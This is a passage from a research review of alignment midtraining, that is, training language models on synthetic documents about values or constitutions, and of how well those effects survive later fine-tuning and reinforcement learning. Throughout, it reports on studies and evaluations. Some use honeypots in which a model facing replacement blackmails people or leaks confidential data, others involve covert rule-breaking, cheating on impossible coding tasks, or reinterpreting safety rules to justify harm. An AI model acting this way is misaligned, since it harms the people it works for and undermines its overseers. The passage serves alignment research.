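Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, fills part of this gap. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents and another on the same amount of misaligned ones. They left this stage out for a third copy.

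All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers deliberately left out safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

As expected, the model trained on aligned documents did best on Tice and colleagues' dilemmas, and the model trained on misaligned documents did worst. The differences among the three models were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the aligned action much more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook dilemmas, which were a little less similar to the documents.

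The effects of the documents mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. OpenAI used seven chat evaluations, including one built from ChatGPT conversations likely to provoke deception and one in which a model facing replacement can blackmail someone. On five of the seven, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The model trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In agentic tests, where the model could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

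On every chat evaluation, training on either set of documents left the model at least as well aligned as the copy trained on neither, and on two tests the improvement was substantial. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI alignment made the subject more salient to the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. The misaligned documents were useful as a second control, because without them the researchers could easily have credited the improvements to the good examples.

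The experiment doesn't establish that reinforcement learning erased what the documents taught. If training on mathematics and code had simply erased it, the differences should have vanished on the dilemmas too. The lesson may have been narrow from the start, with the models learning what to choose in a certain kind of story and not much about how to act. OpenAI's model also differed from Tice and colleagues' in its size, in reasoning before it answered, and in seeing the documents without replay. OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the documents may have made models better at recognizing tests, though it did not measure this.

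The kind of document may also matter. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents about a constitution and found that improvements on unfamiliar agentic tests could last through reinforcement learning.

### A constitution in a 120-billion-weight model

In *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), Cho, Tice and colleagues also used a constitution, with a much larger model than the 6.9-billion-weight ones and a closely matched control. They extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a target of about 250,000 documents about them. They then midtrained an NVIDIA base model with 120 billion weights on a mix of these documents and ordinary high-quality text. The control received only the ordinary text.

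Four models were trained on the constitutional documents. Two were trained on versions with written-out moral reasoning, about 258 million tokens, and two on versions without it, about 137 million. Within each pair, one model was trained on the values in order from most central to most peripheral, and the other on the values mixed together. Neither the written-out reasoning nor the ordering made much lasting difference, so the comparisons below average over all four models.

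The researchers tested every model after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The constitutional models blackmailed less often than the control each time, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning made both the constitutional models and the control more likely to blackmail, but it barely changed the gap between them. The constitutional models also continued to score higher than the control on questions about the values in the documents and on AI safety questions unlike those in the documents.

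Other gains were no longer statistically significant after supervised fine-tuning. Right after midtraining, the constitutional models had done better when a user pressed them over two turns, when two values conflicted, and on a test of whether they behaved differently when told that nobody was monitoring them. Cho and colleagues suggest that the documents changed what the models do by default but did not prepare them to resist pressure. If so, this is a problem for developers, who most need values to hold under pressure and when they conflict.

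This is a strong test of persistence for the post-training it used, because it measured the models before and after and included a matched control. That post-training was small and included neither preference training nor reinforcement learning. The control also had no extra documents about AI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the constitution's content from the effect of training on documents about AI safety in general. This is a particular concern for blackmail, which was one of the two tests in OpenAI's results on which even misaligned documents helped substantially.

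Cho and colleagues also point out that they had no content-matched SFT baseline, meaning a model that skips the constitutional documents but receives the same content later, as example conversations during supervised fine-tuning. Without it, the experiment shows that the documents add something to a particular kind of post-training, but not that midtraining is a better place for that content than post-training, which is what a developer with limited curated material would want to know. The experiments by Tice and colleagues and OpenAI lack this baseline too.

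### Documents and conversations about animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, come closest to such a comparison, though on a far smaller scale. They chose compassion for animals because ordinary post-training rarely addresses it, which makes the effect of added data easier to see. They invented policy memos, research abstracts and news reports in which considering animals' welfare leads to good results, but none of these documents told the reader to care about animals. For comparison, they also wrote question-and-answer pairs with a similar message.

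Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on each of two datasets of about 2,500 examples and tested the models with 26 questions. One question was how to move a colony of foxes out of a city park. Another language model graded the answers on points such as whether they considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

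| Ordinary instruction examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 examples, the documents had no measurable advantage. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that such values may need active preservation to survive ordinary training. The documents' effect fell sharply in the first 2,500 examples, but between 2,500 and 5,000 the document model's score rose by 4 points. The gap closed because the other model's score rose by 10, even though it was learning nothing new about animals. The test partly measures how well a model answers questions at all, which another result confirms. Ordinary instruction training alone raised base Llama's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%.

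Both models had been taught compassion, so neither was a control. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a control model trained on documents about urban density, produced by the same generation process. After 2,700 documents and 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%. The animal-document model also showed more compassion towards people, whom its documents had never mentioned. The two experiments are compatible. Some of the documents' effect survived the instruction training, but by then it was no larger than the effect of training on question-and-answer pairs.

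The two formats are still far from matched in content. The documents contained 5.1 million tokens that counted towards training, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the answers. This makes the documents' early lead less impressive, and it makes it more striking that they had no advantage at the end. The starting model in these comparisons had also already gone through Meta's post-training, so the documents came after the main post-training rather than before it, and the later instruction examples were a small addition. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think this may explain why the values they taught faded more than those in Tice and colleagues' models.

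In another experiment, they did start from a base model, and they compared two kinds of later training. Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion scores, but reinforcement learning with a general helpfulness reward did not. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning tends to erase less. The documents also had a stronger effect when they said that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for animals than when they praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. Documents meant to change how an assistant acts will therefore probably work better if they discuss assistants.

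All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and a 26-question test. The researchers ran the test 30 times, which reduces noise in the answers but can't make up for the small number of questions or for differences between training runs. They also did not check the grading model against human experts.

### When post-training points the other way

In the experiments so far, later training was mostly unrelated to the value taught in the documents. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a little of the later training conflicts with that value. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages, and wrote documents about clerks who follow a charter for sharing out the work fairly. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of these documents, then on ordinary instructions, and then on 8,192 example assignments.

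In one version, the clerk's choice in every example was both the cheapest and the one the charter required. When the researchers then gave the model cases where the cheapest choice violated the charter, it followed the charter 90% of the time. In the other version, 164 of the examples, or 2%, showed the clerk choosing the cheaper crew against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time.

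The model could still explain the charter in conversation, and it claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit about as often as the model trained without conflicting examples. A developer who only interviewed it would therefore have missed the change in its behaviour. Conflicting examples also reversed the effect of documents that favoured profit, though less completely, reducing profitable choices from 92% to 46%.

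These examples taught the same task the researchers tested, which gave them a large advantage over documents that described the motive in general terms. The result therefore doesn't show that 164 examples would outweigh 190 million tokens in every situation. A real assistant's post-training data covers thousands of situations, and a few bad examples in one of them may do less harm in the others. The experiment does show that even a large set of documents can give little protection against direct demonstrations of the opposite behaviour.

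Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence, even without conflicting examples. In a 26-billion-weight Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, the midtraining documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over the control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found the opposite, perhaps because their reward concerned general helpfulness, while this one scored the choices the charter was meant to guide. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason before choosing, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the midtraining documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

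## Can a small document set change what later training teaches?

More encouragingly, models in the trading-clerk experiment learned different things from the same ambiguous examples. Those trained on charter documents learned to follow the charter, and those trained on documents about profit learned to minimize cost. So a document set can affect which of several possible lessons a model learns from later training.

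### Demonstrations that fit more than one value

Demonstrations usually fit more than one rule. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal research update from June 2026, describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear by training it on conversations in which it did so. Each conversation was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" The conversations fit "always ask" as well as they fit the intended rule, "ask when the request is unclear".

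Probability theory gives an idealized picture of how earlier documents could help. Suppose that a learner has to choose between two values, A and B, after seeing demonstrations *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(*d*₁|A)/P(*d*₁|B) × … × P(*d*ₙ|A)/P(*d*ₙ|B).

If every demonstration is equally likely under both values, every likelihood ratio is 1, and even 8,000 demonstrations leave the odds unchanged. If the documents had already made A more likely, it stays more likely. But if the documents have raised the odds of A to 1,000 to 1, three demonstrations that are each ten times as likely under B bring the odds back to even.

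A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation, but the calculation fits how the clerks behaved. They mostly stopped following the charter when 2% of the examples favoured profit, and those were the only examples that distinguished the two motives.

### Two values from one set of cheese preferences

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this idea. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how a developer wants a model to behave. The method first trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations.

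Li and colleagues illustrated this with conversations in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or no wider value. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. For each spec, they trained a copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about it, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

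The two models learned different values. The first preferred cheaper items in areas the conversations never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. Models trained on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations, showed the intended values less strongly.

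That last comparison is needed because documents that praise American values could make a model pro-American without any help from cheese. To find out whether the documents changed what the conversations taught, one needs four models, with and without each ingredient. If *T* is the strength of the value in a model, the quantity of interest is

*T*(both) − *T*(conversations only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither).

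If documents alone add 20 points, conversations alone add 5, and both together add 25, the interaction is zero because the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains. Only a positive interaction means that the documents made the conversations teach more of the intended value.

Baines and colleagues calculated this quantity in an approximate reproduction with six models from different developers. Of the 12 results (two values in each model), six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five could not be distinguished from zero. In the Llama model, the cheese conversations strengthened the effect of the pro-American documents by 16 percentage points but had no effect for affordability. In three other models, the pro-American documents worked better without the cheese conversations. Individual results may be inaccurate because the researchers trained each model only once and had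 to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. The effect still looks real, but unreliable at this scale.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that documents can change what later training teaches. The researchers invented a word for a mode in which an AI may misbehave for research purposes. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on 300 million tokens of documents about this mode, mixed with an equal amount of replay data. Then they fine-tuned it on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed the model in this mode. A comparison model got the same fine-tuning and prompts but no documents, so it had not learned what the word meant.

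When the prompt did not include the word, the comparison model gave harmful advice 49% of the time, while the model trained on the broadest set of documents did so 21% of the time. On tests unlike the fine-tuning data, misaligned behaviour fell from 41% to 17%. When the harmful advice was in German or Shakespearean prose, the models still picked up the style, so the documents had not simply blocked learning.

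The method did not work reliably in a 30-billion-parameter and a 550-billion-parameter model from the same family. Prompts that resembled the training prompts could also bring the bad behaviour back. Openly requesting harmful advice in an ordinary system prompt during fine-tuning, without any documents, worked at least as well.

### From simple conversations to an email agent

Li and colleagues also tested their method on agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent harms people or its employer to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may soon be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The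 demonstrations were one-question conversations, with no tools or email.

The stronger baseline used the same kind of conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents. The table shows how often the models misbehaved. Baines and colleagues later re-tested the released models, and their figures are in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
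|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% (67%) | 48% (48%) | 5% (3%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% (51%) | 14% (14%) | 7% (11%) |

The documents made a large difference for the older model. For Qwen3, conversations alone removed most of the misbehaviour, and in the re-test the documents added only about 3 points of improvement.

In this experiment, the documents came after the models' main post-training. In the comments on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers said they used already instruction-tuned models to see whether the method could reduce misalignment in production models. The cheese experiment, by contrast, started from a base model. The agentic results therefore show that documents can change what a short fine-tuning stage teaches, but not that documents introduced before a full post-training pipeline would have the same effect.

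Li and colleagues then varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer when the conversations contained no written-out reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These figures count only the conversations and leave out the documents, which would be as long as 41,000 conversations if a conversation averaged 1,000 tokens.

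The advantage can also disappear. When Qwen3 was trained on the largest number of conversations with reasoning, its misalignment came close to zero whether or not it had seen the documents, so the test couldn't reveal any remaining difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not help after heavy reasoning training, and that harder tests are needed to find out.

Baines and colleagues also added conversations that contradicted the spec. When these made up 2% of the conversations, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. When they made up 20%, the model with the documents was back to the rate before any of this training. The documents protected the model more than in the trading-clerk experiment, but less than Li and colleagues had reported.

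### Reasons, rules and undemonstrated behaviour

If documents work by explaining demonstrations, the explanations should matter. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer specs of equal length, one that added reasons for the rules and one that added more detailed subrules. Both additions improved behaviour, but reasons were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The rates for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and zero.

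Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving reasons for rules made little difference. They taught three constitutions with the same five rules to separate copies of an open 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The first constitution gave no reasons, the second said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. The result may reflect those particular reasons more than reasons in general, since loyalty to America is an odd basis for honesty. They also trained only one model per constitution.

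A developer would like to demonstrate part of a constitution and have the model learn the rest from documents. The evidence that this works is weak. The trading charter had seven clauses that could decide a choice of crew. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of them in fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the documents. Their 110-billion-parameter model followed the undemonstrated clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control without charter documents. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

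In another experiment, they wrote documents about a fictional "Python 4" programming language with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then fine-tuned models on programs that demonstrated four of the rules. The models used the other four less and less as fine-tuning went on. One possible reason is that a program that follows four new rules and otherwise looks like ordinary Python is evidence that there are only four. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of half a constitution might similarly weaken a model's adherence to the other half.

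### Advice that worked better than practice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in similar tests. The tests were honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers first tried training on demonstrations. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. This data, 30 million tokens in all, closely resembled the tests but only lowered the rate to 15%.

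Next, the researchers generated the responses with a system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thinking, then removed the prompt before training. In these responses, the assistant still resisted every temptation and now explained why. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the data to 85 million tokens.

A quite different dataset of only 3 million tokens matched that result. In its conversations, the user, not the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant answers thoughtfully in line with Claude's constitution. One user, for example, wants to let a power grid's automated defences act with less human approval. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, while training on the near-test scenarios had brought little improvement beyond the test.

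The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely lower than before training.

These results fit the idea that demonstrations alone can be explained in too many ways. An assistant that passes up a chance to commit blackmail may think blackmail is wrong, expect it to fail, or not have noticed the chance. A stated reason rules out most of these explanations. But the rewritten answers probably differed in other ways too, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the reasons.

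### The same content as documents and as conversations

Kutasov and colleagues then tried documents. They thought Claude had resorted to blackmail because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so in unfamiliar agentic situations it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

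In one experiment, researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, then on ordinary chat data. With a large set of both documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The rate was still falling at the largest size tested, 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories that showed good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, cut misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

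The baseline for the first result skipped the document stage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the constitution and how much would have come from any documents about AI and ethics.

Kutasov and colleagues also converted documents into chats, in which the assistant answers a user's question with a lightly reworded version of the document. This is close to the content-matched comparison missing from the studies of constitutional midtraining. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than those trained on the chats, and made up less about it. On open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour, the documents had only a slight advantage. The researchers suggest that a base model already learns facts from documents, whereas chats may teach it that the assistant invents answers on the subject, but they say they don't fully understand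 the difference.

These chats stated what Claude values instead of showing Claude acting on it. Google DeepMind compared documents with demonstrations in Gemini 3 Flash. The demonstrations improved results on all four of its alignment tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from demonstrations, and were much better than demonstrations at teaching the model to state the desired traits. Early versions taught the model to name the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. The team got no benefit from documents for many weeks, often because they damaged the model's general abilities.

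Documents seem to be better at conveying what the values are, and demonstrations at getting a model to act on them. A developer with a small budget might do better to start with a few million tokens of very good demonstrations.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results

To find out whether the benefits last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four snapshots of a smaller, Haiku-class Claude model:

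1. ordinary chat and agentic data only;
2. constitutional documents, then the same ordinary data;
3. constitutional documents, then high-quality harmlessness conversations;
4. constitutional documents, then high-quality conversations about the model's values.

All four snapshots then went through reinforcement learning in environments that targeted harmlessness. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the better-aligned snapshots stayed ahead throughout on honeypots, questions about the constitution and a broad automated assessment. Only the comparison between the first two snapshots isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two also differ in their chat data. No snapshot was trained on the better conversations without the documents.

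In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, aligned documents made little consistent difference outside dilemmas like those in the documents. The two experiments differ in almost every aspect of their design.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Claude's constitution and character, and stories about admirable AIs | Accounts of various AIs choosing the aligned option in a dilemma |
| Comparison | No documents | No documents, or documents about misaligned AIs |
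| Chat data | General, with a little harmlessness data, or high-quality alignment data | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety data |
| Reinforcement learning | Harmlessness environments | Mathematics, coding and reasoning problems |
| Tests | Honeypots, constitution questions, automated assessment | Dilemmas, seven chat tests, covert rule-breaking, impossible coding tasks |

Quantity is an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic's largest document sets were about the size of OpenAI's 340 million tokens.

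Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of control. Both laboratories tested blackmail, and OpenAI saw an improvement there even from documents about misaligned AIs. Anthropic reported no such control, so part of its improvement could have occurred even if its documents hadn't described aligned AIs. The choice of control can't explain all of the disagreement, because on OpenAI's agentic tests the aligned documents made no significant average difference even compared with no documents.

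The kind of document could explain more. A story about what an AI called Astra did in a data centre gives a model little information about who it will be. Anthropic's documents describe Claude by name and explain its values, so later training that teaches the model to be Claude can draw on them. This fits the earlier finding that documents about animal welfare worked better when they mentioned AI assistants. But naming the model can't be essential, since Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misalignment with 14 million tokens of stories meant to improve the model's expectations of AIs in general.

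The cheese experiment suggests why the chat data could matter. If documents work partly by changing what a model learns from demonstrations, they need some relevant demonstrations to have that effect. Anthropic's models had at least a few, while OpenAI's had none.

The type of reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Harmlessness training could have closed the gap between Anthropic's snapshots by teaching the first one the same behaviour, so it is informative that the gap remained. But this training also rewarded roughly what the documents described, so it doesn't show that their effect would survive long training on mathematics and code, which OpenAI used and developers are rapidly expanding. During that training, all three of OpenAI's models improved on every chat test except blackmail, so the documents may have had less to add.

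The two experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell from their results which difference was decisive. The documents and the reinforcement learning are the strongest candidates, and they may have acted together. Each laboratory tested its own models with its own training data, so outsiders can't repeat either experiment exactly. Anthropic uses these methods in its products, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that undocumented details of Anthropic's training may affect whether others get the same results.

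Khursheed and colleagues tried a harsher kind of reinforcement learning that rewarded models for breaking a rule in their constitution. The models learned to break it, and after one version of this training, their reasoning usually included an argument that the rule didn't apply. Some of their character survived in situations unlike the ones this training rewarded. The researchers suggest that earlier studies may have found persistence because their reinforcement learning didn't reward the opposite of what the models had learned.

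Two of the rules in these constitutions were preferences taken from the cheese experiment. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived the later training, but the broader preference for America often weakened, even when the reward was unrelated to it.

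## Is it better to add the data early, late or throughout?

Adding the data late leaves less training before release that could overwrite what the model learned from it. Adding it early could give it more influence, because a model builds later learning on the representations it already has. Spreading it throughout training lets the model see it both early and near the end, and may also benefit from the spacing effect, in which repetitions spread over time are remembered better than repetitions close together.

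These arguments differ most in what they predict about later fine-tuning. If fine-tuning removed the same fraction of every earlier gain, the dataset with the largest effect at release would still have the largest effect afterwards. Early data can overtake late data only by losing a smaller fraction of its gain. Suppose late data raises a score by 10 points and keeps 30% of that gain through later fine-tuning, while early data raises it by 6 points and keeps 70%. Late data is 4 points ahead at release, but after fine-tuning its gain is 3 points and the early data's is 4.2.

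| When the data comes | Predicted effect at release | Predicted effect after more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Largest, because little training has followed it | Still largest, if all lessons fade at the same rate |
| Early only | Small, unless later learning builds on it | Fades least, if it shaped representations that later training leaves alone |
| Throughout | Close to late data, because some copies are recent | Ahead of late data, if an early start or spacing makes the lesson more durable |

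### Late usually means a low learning rate

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, so a model usually trains on late data at a lower rate than on early data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* reports a direct test of timing with 610-million-weight models, each trained on 50 billion tokens. Of these, 5 billion came from a mixture with more code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, the researchers trained ten models, each with those 5 billion tokens in a different tenth of the run.

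The best position for the code-rich text depended on the learning-rate schedule. When the rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the text helped most before the drop. When the rate declined steadily to zero, the best position was near the end, but probably a little before the final steps. All these measurements came straight after training, so they don't show which placement would have survived fine-tuning best.

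*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. The model's developers raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training under two learning-rate schedules. This helped when the rate stayed constant until that stage and then fell sharply during it. Under a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls gradually over most of the run, the model scored slightly worse than without the extra curated data. The developers suspect that a model needs time to adjust to a new mixture and that the learning rate under the cosine schedule was by then too low for it to do so.

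Liu and colleagues trained models with 70 million and 160 million weights on 128 billion tokens, introducing code after 12 to 105 billion tokens at mixing ratios from 10% to 80%. An 80% ratio gave the best results on code when it began early, but did much worse than a 10% ratio when it began at 105 billion tokens.

Starting earlier also meant training on far more code. If each mixture ran to the end of training, 80% code from the earliest start comes to about 93 billion tokens, compared with 2.3 billion for 10% from the latest start. Three intermediate runs offer a more informative comparison, in which results were best with 10% code starting 42 billion tokens into training, worse with 20% starting at 63 billion, and worst with 30% starting at 84 billion. By the same calculation, the first run included about 9 billion tokens of code and the other two about 13 billion each, so a shortage of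 code can't explain the decline.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had become less able to adapt. But the learning rate followed a cosine schedule and had fallen to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens, which could have had the same effect.

### Why a closer starting point reduces forgetting

Liu and colleagues also argue that midtraining protects earlier knowledge by bringing the model closer to what fine-tuning will teach. They derive an upper limit on how much the loss on pretraining text can rise during fine-tuning:

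rise in pretraining loss ≤ −η × Σ (*g*(pretraining) · *g*(task)) + *L*η × (starting task loss − best possible task loss).

Here η is the step size, the two *g*s are the gradients of the two losses at each fine-tuning step, and *L* limits how quickly the gradient of the pretraining loss can change. The sum is positive when the same updates improve both losses and negative when updates that improve one worsen the other. The last term measures how much the model still has to learn. Midtraining on data similar to the fine-tuning task reduces that amount, which lowers the limit on forgetting. Actual forgetting could be anywhere below the limit, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that the model forgets less.

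Midtraining a 1-billion-weight model on mathematics before fine-tuning it on school mathematics problems lowered its loss on those problems to 0.851, from 0.942 in the web-text control. It also lowered the loss on web text after fine-tuning, from 3.134 to 3.018. Midtraining on code instead raised the web-text loss slightly, to 3.158, so the benefit depended on the midtraining data matching the fine-tuning data.

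Retaining web text is different from retaining a curated dataset, but the derivation applies to any earlier data, including documents about a value. It implies that a developer could help a model retain what it learned from such documents by making the start of post-training less abrupt, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### The same tokens, divided between two stages

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, post-trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Each model saw every token of the music dataset exactly once, but the researchers varied how much of it the model saw during pretraining, from none to all, and left the rest for post-training. They repeated this with music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million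 tokens.

Before the chemistry training, the models that had received all the music in post-training predicted music best. Afterwards the order reversed, and models did better the more of the music they had seen in pretraining. If all the models had forgotten at the same rate, the order would not have changed. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to split the music between pretraining and post-training. That makes sense for a developer who cares about music prediction both before and after the chemistry training, since the loss afterwards kept falling as the pretraining share rose.

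The experiment uses the same tokens in two ways that differ in more than timing. In pretraining, the music was diluted with web text and spread over a long run, while in post-training the model trained on the music alone, with a separate learning-rate schedule.

Early exposure can also have an advantage that doesn't show at release. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues continued post-training until the models stopped improving. The models then predicted music about equally well whether or not they had seen it in pretraining, but those that had seen it forgot less during the chemistry training. This experiment didn't keep total exposure equal, because the early data was in addition to full post-training.

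Results for models with 1 billion weights were mostly similar. When the post-training data was music or Tulu 3, a recent instruction dataset that includes safety examples, early exposure improved the trade-off between remembering that data and learning the next task. Early exposure made no noticeable difference with FLAN, an older instruction dataset.

The researchers also looked for the effect in OLMo 2 7B, whose pretraining they could not change. They fine-tuned its SFT version on chemistry and measured how much it forgot of its own SFT examples. Among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well, those that the base model had already predicted well were forgotten about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones. This is only a correlation, but it comes from a much larger model.

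### How early exposure could protect a lesson

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network. In a simplified version, the strength of one feature is the product of two weights, *a* and *b*, one in each layer. Suppose that the music data requires a strength of β, and that *c* measures how strongly the current training data uses the feature. The loss from this feature is

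½ *c* (*ab* − β)²,

and its gradients are *c*(*ab* − β)*b* for the weight *a* and *c*(*ab* − β)*a* for the weight *b*. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero too, and the network can't learn the feature however long it trains on music.

Ordinary pretraining text doesn't use the music feature, so both of its weights stay near zero. Mixing a little music into pretraining moves them away from zero, and post-training can then store new information about music in this separate feature. Chemistry text doesn't use the feature either, so *c* is zero during the last stage and the feature survives, like the unconstrained weight in the earlier two-weight example. Without early exposure, post-training has to fit the music by changing features that other subjects also use, and training on chemistry then overwrites those changes.

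A real network's weights are rarely exactly zero, and fine-tuning can teach a network new things. The model therefore shows how early exposure could help, but it probably overestimates how much a late start limits learning.

### When the dataset is very small

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti et al., 2026) also reports results from mixing fine-tuning data into pretraining, but with the data repeated many times. Models with 1 billion weights were trained on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of which came from a specialized dataset of 300 million tokens. At 5%, the model saw that dataset about 33 times. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, loss on unseen text from it was 2.0% lower for music, 1.5% lower for mathematical proofs and 0.8% lower for chemistry than with fine-tuning alone.

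The models that saw the data only in fine-tuning saw it fewer times, but more repetition would not have let them catch up. The researchers let every model repeat the data for as long as that improved its predictions on unseen text. In fine-tuning, the models began to overfit after about five passes, so they kept improving on the training text but got worse on new text. They could repeat the data far more during pretraining because it was mixed with web text.

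The result changed when only 30 million tokens were available, which is closer to the size of many curated datasets. Adding them at a 1% ratio in the last 20 billion tokens then worked better than adding them from the start. Baek and colleagues attribute this to overfitting from too much repetition in the full-length runs. However, their lowest full-length ratio was 0.1% of 200 billion tokens, which equals 1% of 20 billion. Both are 200 million tokens, or about seven passes through the data. Adding the data late therefore worked better even when the number of passes was the same.

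This agrees with Feng and colleagues' measurements at release. Baek and colleagues did not then fine-tune the models on an unrelated subject, so their results don't show whether the advantage of adding the data late would have lasted.

### Can early data work without later copies?

In most of these experiments, data introduced early keeps appearing until the end of pretraining, so the effect of starting early can't be separated from the effect of spreading the data out. Data that appears only early usually does badly. For example, Wei and colleagues' models forgot passages they saw only in the first quarter of training.

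*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports an exception. The researchers trained models on abstract data before, during or after pretraining on natural language. The data helped most when it came first and less when it interrupted language training. When it came last, it didn't improve question answering on average, even at the best learning rate they tried. Abstract exercises may teach a general skill that the model keeps practicing on later text, whereas later text doesn't reinforce what the model learned from a particular passage.

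Starting early may also help a small model learn from later data. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained models of 100 million to 1 billion weights on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and then mainly on English. These models ended up worse at English than models trained on English in both halves of training. Using a repeated sample of the English text for 30% of all updates reduced this gap and also lowered the combined loss on both kinds of data.

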